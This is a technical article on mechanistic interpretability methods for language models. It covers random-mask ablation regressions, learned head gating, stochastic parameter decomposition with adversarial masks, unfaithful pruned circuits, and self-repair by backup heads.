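Denser masks turn each head off more often, which gives more measurements of it, but each measurement comes from a more damaged network. Bair and colleagues mostly settled on masks that turn off 1 to 5 percent of heads.

The paper gives 100 masks at 1 percent as a lower bound, because that is enough to switch off every head once. But the ten or so heads in each mask are always on or off together, so no regression can separate their effects. For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the paper uses 100 masks at 2 percent, which switches off each head about twice. If the masks are otherwise random, roughly one head in five still shares both of its masks with another head.

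This may partly explain why the method doesn't always find the same heads as single ablation. With 100 masks, its top two heads included on average one of the top two from single ablation. With 300 masks, the overlap rose to two thirds. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads cause most of the damage on GSM8K, about 35 points between them, and that the rest are less important and harder to rank. Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model independently supports the choice of those two heads, because it found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

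At the other extreme, dense masks often turn off a universal head, and the score then falls so far that the run provides little information about the other heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random mask includes at least one of the three universal heads 6 percent of the time when 2 percent of heads are off, and 27 percent when 10 percent are off.

In a model with 1,024 heads, Quirke's two designs, 256 masks with 32 heads off and 1,024 masks with eight off, both switch off each head eight times on average. The second design takes four times as many runs but damages the network much less in each one. It also reduces noise, because each time a head is off, only seven others are off with it instead of 31. If heads have independent effects, the random variation these other heads add to that head's average is about half as large.

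Quirke recovered the effects with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds heads to the model one at a time and refits after each, stopping at 20. The masks identified the main arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B and the top head for questions about digits in Llama-3-8B, such as whether a number is odd. They did not recover all of the five-head sets that Quirke had found by ablating heads directly. (Quirke doesn't report which design found which heads.)

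The arithmetic head was easy to find because removing it alone did 0.258 nats of damage, while none of the other four heads in its set did more than 0.05. The two methods also measured different things. The direct search ranked heads by how much more their removal harmed the target task than any other task, while the regression on the masks estimated harm to one task at a time. A head whose removal harms every task could therefore rank high in the regression but be missing from the five-head set.

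The effects may also not be sparse for some of these tasks. When Quirke compared the chosen sets with random ones, damage was concentrated in a few heads for several Qwen tasks, but many heads had mildly positive effects in several Llama and Mistral tasks. A method that keeps only 20 heads sets the effects of all the others to zero.

### Where the additive model fails

In the earlier example of two duplicate heads, the loss rises by one nat only when both are off. If each head is off in half of the runs, independently of the other, the best additive fit gives each an effect of 0.5 nats.

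| Heads on | Actual score | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | −0.25 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.75 |

The fit is wrong in every row. It predicts damage from removing one head, which causes none, and too little damage from removing both. More data would not help, because the additive model cannot represent damage that depends on two heads at once. Self-repair causes interactions of this kind.

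The fitted effect also depends on the density of the masks. If each head is off with probability $p$, each of the two heads gets an effect of exactly $p$ nats, because removing one matters only when the other is also off. That is 0.5 nats with half the heads off, 0.1 with 10 percent off and 0.02 with 2 percent off. A regression coefficient therefore measures a head's average effect when a certain fraction of the other heads are also off. If the coefficients will be used in a sweep, the masks should switch off about as many heads as the sweep does.

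Predicting the scores of held-out masks can reveal the problem. In this example, the additive model explains a fraction $2p/(1+p)$ of the variation in those scores. That is two thirds with half the heads off and 18 percent with a tenth off, however many masks the researcher used for fitting. A large error on held-out masks can also come from noisy estimates, and checking whether fitting with more masks reduces the error can help distinguish the two causes.

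This check works only if the held-out masks trigger the interaction. If each mask turns off 2 percent of heads, the chance that at least one of 100 masks turns off both backups is about 4 percent, so the additive model would usually appear accurate. Testing on denser masks, which turn off more heads, makes the error easier to find. Shah and colleagues tested at several densities, but they measured correlation, which stays high even if every predicted effect is twice as large as it should be. A plot of predicted against actual scores would show this error.

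One result from a different setting is hard to reconcile with any additive model. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed the stored keys and values from one copy of Qwen3-4B to another copy that could also read the problem. They adapted Bair and colleagues' regression to rank the 288 groups of keys and values, then kept only some of the groups and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7 percent with all 288 groups, 87.6 percent with the top 50, and 60.5 percent with 50 random groups. With ten groups, the top-ranked set reached 88.3 percent and a random set did about as well.

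Average accuracy over random sets fell from about 88 percent to 60.5 and then rose to 91.7 as the number of groups kept changed. If effects were additive, it would have changed in a straight line with that number. An unlucky draw may account for some of the dip, but the researchers also suggest that the groups may interact.

A regression can include interactions by adding a term for each pair of heads, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 1,024 heads form more than half a million. ProxySPEX estimates interactions from a limited number of masks. Bair and colleagues still used 500 evaluations to apply it to just 96 heads. Ablating the five heads it found lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for their own additive method, which used 300 evaluations to cover all 1,024 heads. Modelling interactions therefore made little difference to finding the heads whose ablation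 lowers the score most, although it may matter more for estimating the effect of ablating a whole set.

### Alternatives to the regression

For a small set of heads, a researcher can test every combination. Quirke did this for each set of five heads, which takes 31 ablations and shows how far the combined effects differ from the sum of the single effects. For the five arithmetic heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the damage from removing each head separately summed to 0.385 nats, and removing all five at once caused 0.364 nats, so the additive model was nearly right. For the five digit heads in Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.718 and 0.543, so adding the single effects overstated the damage by about a third. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each added head, reaching 1,023 for ten heads and more than a million for 20.

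In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues estimate which masks are likely given that the network answered correctly, rather than predicting the score from the mask. They start by treating all masks as equally likely, then weight each by its odds of success, $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy with that mask. A mask with 95 percent accuracy gets 19 times the weight of one with 50 percent. After weighting, a component that is on in nearly all masks is necessary, one that is off in nearly all of them lowers accuracy, and one that is on in about half makes little difference.

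This distribution also contains information about interactions between components. Suppose accuracy is 95 percent if at least one of two backup heads is on and 50 percent if both are off. Each head is then on in about 66 percent of the weighted masks, which makes both look only slightly useful. But masks with both heads off are much rarer than they would be if the heads were independent. Nam and colleagues measure this dependence by how much lower the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of whole masks is than the sum of the components' separate entropies, which is about 9 percent in this example.

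The researchers tested the method on a small network that predicts features of 350 animals, ablating units in a 24-unit layer that represents which kind of feature to predict. The entropy was 4.62 percent lower on average, and they concluded that the units work mostly independently. They list scaling as a limitation, since even 24 units have almost 17 million possible masks. When all masks start out equally likely, a typical mask also switches off half of the components, which would probably leave a large language model unable to do the task.

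*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) replaces random masks with learned ones. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusts the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task. It does this twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes if the gate stays closed both times, and is irrelevant if the gate opens in one run and closes in the other. Because there is only one number to learn per head, this takes minutes even in models with billions of parameters.

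Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each of four Llama models, and the results varied considerably between runs. On syntax tasks, between 68 and 73 percent of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but no more than 1.5 percent did in all ten. Results on mathematics tasks were more consistent, with 18 to 38 percent of heads helpful in every run. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Backup heads would produce this pattern, because the pressure to close gates can remove either of two backups but not both, and which one survives may vary between runs. Nam and colleagues therefore say that researchers may need to fit the gates several times.

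## Random masks over components judged unimportant

A sweep tests whether the components named in a claim are necessary by ablating them and looking for damage. The converse test ablates components outside the claim to check whether the important ones are sufficient whatever the others do. If a component is unimportant on some input, removing it fully or partly, alone or with any other unimportant components, should not change the output.

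*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) builds this test into a method for finding components. The method learns how to divide the network's weights into components and, at the same time, how important each component is on each input. The scores discussed earlier take the components as given, in the form of whole heads and neurons.

### Pieces, importances and masks

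The method first writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^\top$ measures the incoming activity along the direction $V_c$ and writes a proportional amount along the direction $U_c$. A loss term penalises any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix. The number of pieces $C$ can exceed the number of rows or columns, because a matrix in a network can implement more operations than it has dimensions.

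Next, a very small network for each piece predicts the piece's causal importance $g_c(x)$ on input $x$, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that the network can do without the piece on this input, and 1 means that the piece has to stay intact. The method then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, all values being equally likely, and computes the mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c.$$

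These masks can take any value between off (0) and on (1), and the importance sets the lowest value allowed.

| Random number $r$ | Mask if $g = 0$ | Mask if $g = 0.5$ | Mask if $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all draws | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The method multiplies every piece by its mask, runs the network, and penalises any change in the output. Because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal, Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the network with only one matrix masked at a time. One random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

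The network could satisfy this loss trivially by giving every piece an importance of 1, since no mask would then change anything. A last term therefore penalizes importance by summing $g_c(x)^p$ over all pieces, for some positive power $p$, and multiplying the total by a weight $\beta$.

A single piece shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose that removing it changes the output by $e$, that partial removal has a proportional effect, and that the loss is the squared change. Averaged over the random draws, the loss with $p = 1$ is

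$$\frac{e^2 (1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g,$$

which is lowest at $g = 1 - 3\beta/(2e^2)$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\beta = 0.01$, a piece with an effect of 1 gets an importance of 0.985, a piece with an effect of 0.2 gets 0.625, and a piece with an effect of 0.1 gets zero. "Unimportant" therefore means that the piece's effect is too small to justify the charge, and the threshold depends on $\beta$.

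### Toy networks with known structure

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose inner workings they largely knew. The simplest network compresses five inputs into a layer of two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only a few inputs are active at a time, and each uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the correct pieces are the five columns. The method started with 20 pieces. Five matched the columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity between columns and pieces was 1.000, and the pieces were 0.993 times as long as the columns. In a version with 40 inputs and a layer of ten numbers, the similarity was 1.000 and the length ratio was 1.010. An earlier method from the same line of research had recovered pieces only about 0.9 times as long as they should be.

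They then inserted an extra matrix that passes its input on unchanged. Since every input uses all of this matrix, the method should not split it into pieces for different inputs. In the small network, the method found two pieces for the extra matrix, the minimum for a matrix of that rank, and again found five for the columns. The earlier method failed on this network.

A harder network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function has to share neurons with others. The method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, and their output matrix into 50 pieces that were nearly always important together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism. They had been unsure what the right answer was for the output matrix, so that result is a weaker check than the first. The method gave similar results when they spread the neurons over two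 or three layers, though these results varied with the random seed.

The strength of the penalty on importance, $\beta$, also mattered. When $\beta$ was too low, many components counted as important for the same function. When it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and the masked network no longer reproduced the original output.

### Why every subset has to be tested

Removing all the components judged unimportant together is only one of many possible ablations, and it can give a misleading answer. Suppose that on some input component A raises the log-probability of the correct token by 2 nats and component B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the log-probability unchanged, but removing only A lowers it by 2 nats and removing only B raises it by 2. A researcher who tested only the joint removal would call both unimportant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun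 and colleagues, 2026) argues that both should count as important.

Random masks reveal the cancellation quickly. If both components have an importance of zero, the masks change the log-probability by $2(m_A - m_B)$ nats. The size of this change averages 0.67 nats and exceeds 1 nat in a quarter of draws. The error disappears completely only if both components have an importance of 1.

If two components back each other up, they cannot both have an importance of zero. But giving one an importance of 1 makes the other removable, so which one counts as important may be arbitrary.

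Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of what joint removal would allow. Someone could invent a separate component for every input that produces the right output on that input, and declare all the others unimportant there. With only the important component on, the output would always be correct, but the components would amount to a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Testing other subsets of components exposes this, because switching on a component invented for one input disrupts the output on another.

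The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, then both sets together should give the right output on both inputs. This follows only if turning on some of the components that are unimportant on an input doesn't make the output for that input wrong.

Testing every subset can be too strict if the pieces are smaller than the real mechanisms. If A and B are two halves of one mechanism, ablating A alone tests a situation that might not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that ablating rank-one pieces separately is a stricter test than ablating the larger components that contain them, but they don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

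### Random and adversarial masks

Nobody can test every subset, and random sampling can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 100 components have an importance of zero, and on a given input 50 of them each raise the correct token's log-probability by 0.1 nats while the other 50 each lower it by the same amount. Under random masks, the change in log-probability has a standard deviation of about 0.29 nats. Removing exactly the 50 helpful components lowers the log-probability by 5 nats, or more than 17 standard deviations, so random sampling would practically never find that subset.

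Random masks can also miss much simpler cases. If thousands of pieces each get an independent random number, the average is almost exactly 0.5 in every run. A typical token in the language model described below has 9,767 unimportant pieces, so the average nearly always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. The masks therefore leave these pieces at about half strength overall and almost never come close to switching them all off.

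For the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the numbers $r_c$ to change the output as much as possible. It can't affect pieces with an importance of 1, because their masks are 1 for every value of $r_c$. The researchers trained the decomposition against both random and adversarial masks. In an otherwise identical run without the adversary, the masked model did worse, especially when the $r_c$ were small and the unimportant pieces were therefore nearly off.

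A test with an unrestricted adversary would reject decompositions that most researchers would accept. When a network packs many operations into few dimensions, the operations not in use still add a little noise to the output. This noise mostly cancels, but an adversary can remove the components whose noise shifts the output in one direction and keep those that shift it in the other, as in the example of 100 components.

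When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch of text, which limits how closely it can fit its masks to one input. Suppose the 100 components push up or down at random on each of 128 inputs. The best single mask lowers the average log-probability by only about 0.35 nats, because a component that helps the adversary on one input hurts it on another. If the same 50 components helped on every input, a single mask could still lower the average by the full 5 nats. The restriction thus separates noise from systematic errors in the decomposition.

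Sharing one set of numbers across all the text would guard more strictly against noise but take too much compute. During training, the adversary instead keeps its numbers from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. This could leave it stuck in a weak attack, so during evaluation it starts afresh on each batch and takes more steps.

### Measurements on a small language model

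The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 percent, had an importance above zero at a given token.

If the other components were truly unimportant, the model would predict text equally well however they were altered. The table gives the model's average prediction loss in nats.

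| Pieces left on | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Switching off every piece with zero importance raises the loss by 0.22 nats compared with leaving all the pieces on, nearly twice the increase from random masks. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27 percent of its training and 2.94 after 12 percent. The pieces judged unimportant therefore contribute something, at least in combination.

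Adversarial masks did far more damage. The next table shows how far the masked model's predictions were from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random masks gave a divergence of about 0.24 in a slightly easier test that masked only some of the matrices at once. If divergence is measured from the original model's predictions, as is usual, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. On that measure, the masked model was much worse than uniform guessing after 160 steps, even though the adversary had changed only pieces that the method had marked as wholly or partly removable.

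Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand unlimited optimisation, but they suspect much more robustness is achievable. As a practical standard, they suggest that the ablations researchers actually want to perform should rarely hit a harmful combination. This seems reasonable for someone who removes a few pieces to edit a model. It offers less protection when an optimiser chooses the ablations, because the optimiser may find the same unusual combinations as the adversary.

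Testing many combinations did help in a comparison with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using few active features. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders. When each transcoder received the original model's activity, as in training, the best of these raised the prediction loss by only 0.18 nats. When each instead received input containing the errors of earlier transcoders, those trained on the original activity raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under either condition, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders were on the original activity, but it depended much less on the test matching the training.

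The importances come from a large network, whose layer sizes imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Such a network could select pieces that happen to add up to the right output but aren't the ones the model relies on. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they could get almost perfect predictions from the important pieces alone by training for that directly, but this would not show that the decomposition was any more faithful. Random and adversarial masks make it harder to get the right output from pieces the model doesn't rely on.

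The pieces also vary between training runs. For each piece in one run, the researchers looked for the most similar piece in another, and the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have several equally faithful decompositions. But a claim about a single piece may depend on the random seed.

The masks never ablate pieces that are important on every token, so they provide little information about how to divide those pieces. One commenter in a discussion of the post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected the method to struggle if a layer contained many circuits all in use on every token.

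### Pruned circuits that mislead

The same problem can arise when researchers prune a network to find a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to isolate the part responsible for each of several tasks. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments and also found that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones. But several tests suggested that the circuits did not show how the full models worked.

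Drori started with the task of continuing prompts such as "when mia was at the park" with the right pronoun. He then replaced it with a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit with more than 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 nodes (single activations inside the network), compared with about ten for the real task. The model had never learned the nonsensical task, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

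Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not just be choosing the opposite. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

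In the comments on the post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition offered an explanation. If an optimiser can switch off many nodes in a large network, it can select important nodes whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The remedy would be to choose which nodes to keep and let an adversary decide which of the others to ablate, again with one choice for a whole batch. The researcher reported seeing similar problems when pruning with parameter decomposition, but did not report testing this remedy on Drori's circuits. The post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also said that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered to particular predictions.

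One of Drori's own checks fits the cancellation explanation. Drori ablated nodes one at a time and listed the 20 whose removal raised the task loss most. The circuits examined contained few of these nodes, so pruning had removed together many nodes that would each have raised the loss if removed alone. Drori suspects a different explanation, that many of these nodes merely keep the network's activity in its normal range, much as a constant would.

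Rescaling can also make a circuit's success misleading. Pruning reduces the total activity, and the network's final normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few nodes can have much more influence than they did in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another. The commenter argued that adversarial ablation would make this fix unnecessary.

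Another reader objected that a usable part found among many random ones can still be informative. The reader compared the result to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well by themselves. Drori replied that those subnetworks are trained, whereas earlier studies cited in the post got good performance by masking networks with random weights. A circuit's accuracy can therefore come from the search for the mask rather than from anything the network learned.

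In the converse test, a researcher keeps a named set of heads on and switches off random subsets of the rest. Switching off large subsets will damage the network in general ways even if the named heads have the claimed role, so this test needs a matched control too. For the control, the researcher keeps on a random set of equally important heads instead and switches off equally large subsets of the others. If the behaviour survives equally well in both cases, the test gives no reason to single out the named heads.

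## Redundant components and self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive different inputs and may produce different outputs. Sometimes these changes make up for part of the missing contribution, an effect known as self-repair. It happens within one forward pass, with no change to the model's weights. Because of self-repair, the damage from ablating a component can be much smaller than the component's contribution to the intact network.

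### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the correct token's logit. Removing the component while holding every later component at its original output would lower the logit by that amount. The total effect is the change in the logit when later components recompute their outputs after the removal, and an ordinary ablation measures this. The table shows an invented example in which head A comes before head B and an MLP.

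| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact | Head A off |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| MLP | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Head A has a direct effect of 2.0, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the difference as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

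where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Here it is −0.7 − (−2.0) = 1.3. Head B supplies 0.9 of this by taking over part of A's job. The MLP supplies the other 0.4, because it had been cancelling part of A's output and now has less to cancel.

Later components can also add to the damage from an ablation. If head B depended on A's output, ablating A might lower the logit by more than 2.0. Many early components have almost no direct effect on the output and influence it through later ones, so direct effects can't simply replace ablation as an importance score.

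### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, and recorded the change in the logit of the model's original top answer. For most prompts and layers, this change was smaller than the layer's direct effect on that logit. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later components.

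In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation, and nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

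Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can compensate.

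### How the repair happens

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. In Pythia 1B, they ablated each head over a million tokens of the model's training data. They also tested several other models, focusing on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model more than compensated, so it did better without the head.

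Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which scales up what remains after an ablation just as it does after pruning. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, and that number falls if the ablated head's output agreed with the rest of the stream. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, the change in the logit is

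$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The amplification adds 0.30 to the logit and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, because the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the direct effect.

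Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, because the ratio is unstable when the direct effect is small. (Elsewhere they give 30 percent as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity.)

Another part of self-repair comes from erasure, in which a later component cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. Many other neurons also change slightly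 in both directions, so a list of the largest changes makes the repair look more concentrated than it is.

Erasure also happens without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Ablating the first layer would then remove both its contribution and the correction, which looks like repair even though no other component has taken over. This cannot explain the backup heads found in GPT-2, which does not show the pattern.

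This distinction affects how to interpret a small total effect. If later components normally erase 70 percent of a head's contribution, the remaining 30 percent is a fair measure of what the head adds on net. But if a backup takes over when the head is ablated, the total effect understates what the head contributed to the output before the ablation.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

GPT-2 small has three heads, called name movers, that contribute most to predicting the correct name in prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Eight backup heads contribute more when those three are turned off. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group contributes to the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

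| Contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers off |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The documented backups offset 1.11 of the loss and the other heads 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' response.

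To find backups, the method ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already off. It then ranks the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

Here $P$ is the set of name movers, $u$ is the candidate, and $z_M$ contains the logits of all possible next tokens with the set $M$ ablated. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. For 141 candidates, the method takes 283 ablations.

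Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model. Suppose the output is $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are on and 0 when they are off, and $b$ is defined the same way for the backup. When $q$ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of $b$, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are both zero. When $q$ is 0, the output equals $b$.

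They scored each ranking by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Ranking | AUROC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth expressed as a ratio | 0.984 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers' | 0.93 |
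| Attention to the correct name | 0.96 |
| Change in direct effect when the name movers go off | 0.971 |

Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model helped considerably, because many heads that matter once the name movers are off also mattered before. Even so, only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20. Two other successful rankings, by correlated activity and by attention to the correct name, need no ablation. The proof therefore applies to scores based on a head's own activity, gradient and ablation effect, not to everything a researcher can observe in the intact model. Ranking by the change in direct effect has an advantage in this comparison, because the original researchers identified the backups in much the same way.

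Gong and colleagues also used a matched control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name movers in behavioural damage, change in output and depth. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed. However, they matched on damage after repair, so a random set that lowers the margin by 0.28 may have a direct effect far below the name movers' 2.52. Removing either of two sets of heads with other known roles did more damage, about 1.3 each, but recovered the backups less well (0.688 and 0.359), so severity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

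To test whether the heads labelled as backups actually carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues turned off the name movers and held selected heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.90 for the eight heads with the most growth, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The documented backups had been supplying an extra 1.11, so other components apparently made up for about half of that when the backups were held fixed.

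The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads with the most growth to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than a stricter control, adding the next-ranked heads with the same role.

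### Consequences for the sweep

Because single ablation underestimates the importance of both primary heads and their backups, matching can place them in the wrong stratum. The amount of self-repair may also depend on a head's role. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that models don't seem to compensate for the ablation of heads that copy earlier text. If so, a copying head and a control with equal ablation scores could have very different direct effects.

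Redundancy can create a false role effect. Suppose a named set contains five primaries and a backup for each. On any kind of text, removing a primary alone raises the loss by 0.05 nats, removing its backup alone raises it by 0.01, and removing both raises it by 0.25. The ten importance scores add up to 0.30 nats, but ablating the whole set raises the loss by 1.25. Ablating ten controls with the same scores and no backups among them raises it by only 0.30. The difference of 0.95 nats comes entirely from redundancy.

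Running the same comparison on unrelated text would reveal the problem, because the gap would appear there too. To fix it, the researcher matches whole sets, ablating the named set and each control set on unrelated text and keeping the controls that do about the same joint damage. If no control set does, the study lacks overlap, even though each stratum seemed to contain enough heads.

The opposite error occurs when the backups are outside the named set. If the set contains only the five primaries, ablating it raises the loss by 0.25 nats, the same as ablating its controls, however large the primaries' direct effects are. A sweep over GPT-2 small's three name movers would miss most of their contribution for the same reason.

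Random masks of moderate size reveal some of this redundancy because they sometimes remove a primary and a backup together, which single ablation never does. A regression with interactions can then detect such pairs. But random masks are poor at finding larger groups. In a model with 144 heads, a random mask of 20 heads that includes a particular primary has a 69 percent chance of including at least one of its eight backups, but only about a one in 47 million chance of including all eight. A researcher who suspects a large group of backups has to ablate it deliberately.

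Large masks also impair self-repair. Ablating half the heads removes about four of the eight backups and alters the inputs to the others. Each further ablation can then do more damage than it would in the intact model. A gap that appears only at large budgets is weaker evidence for a role than a gap at small budgets, because it may mean that the named heads had better backups than the controls.

A researcher can add the named set's backups to the set and test the enlarged set. The researcher must then do the same for every control set, because a search for heads that increase the damage when ablated will usually find some. For a named set of 20 heads in the 144-head model, this takes another 125 ablations per control set, or 2,500 for 20 control sets.

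### Overdetermined causes

Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that a well-known philosophical objection to this idea also applies to neural networks. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, which philosophers call overdetermination. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, so her rock does not count as a cause under this definition. Billy's rock does not count either, for the same reason, so the broken bottle is left without a cause.

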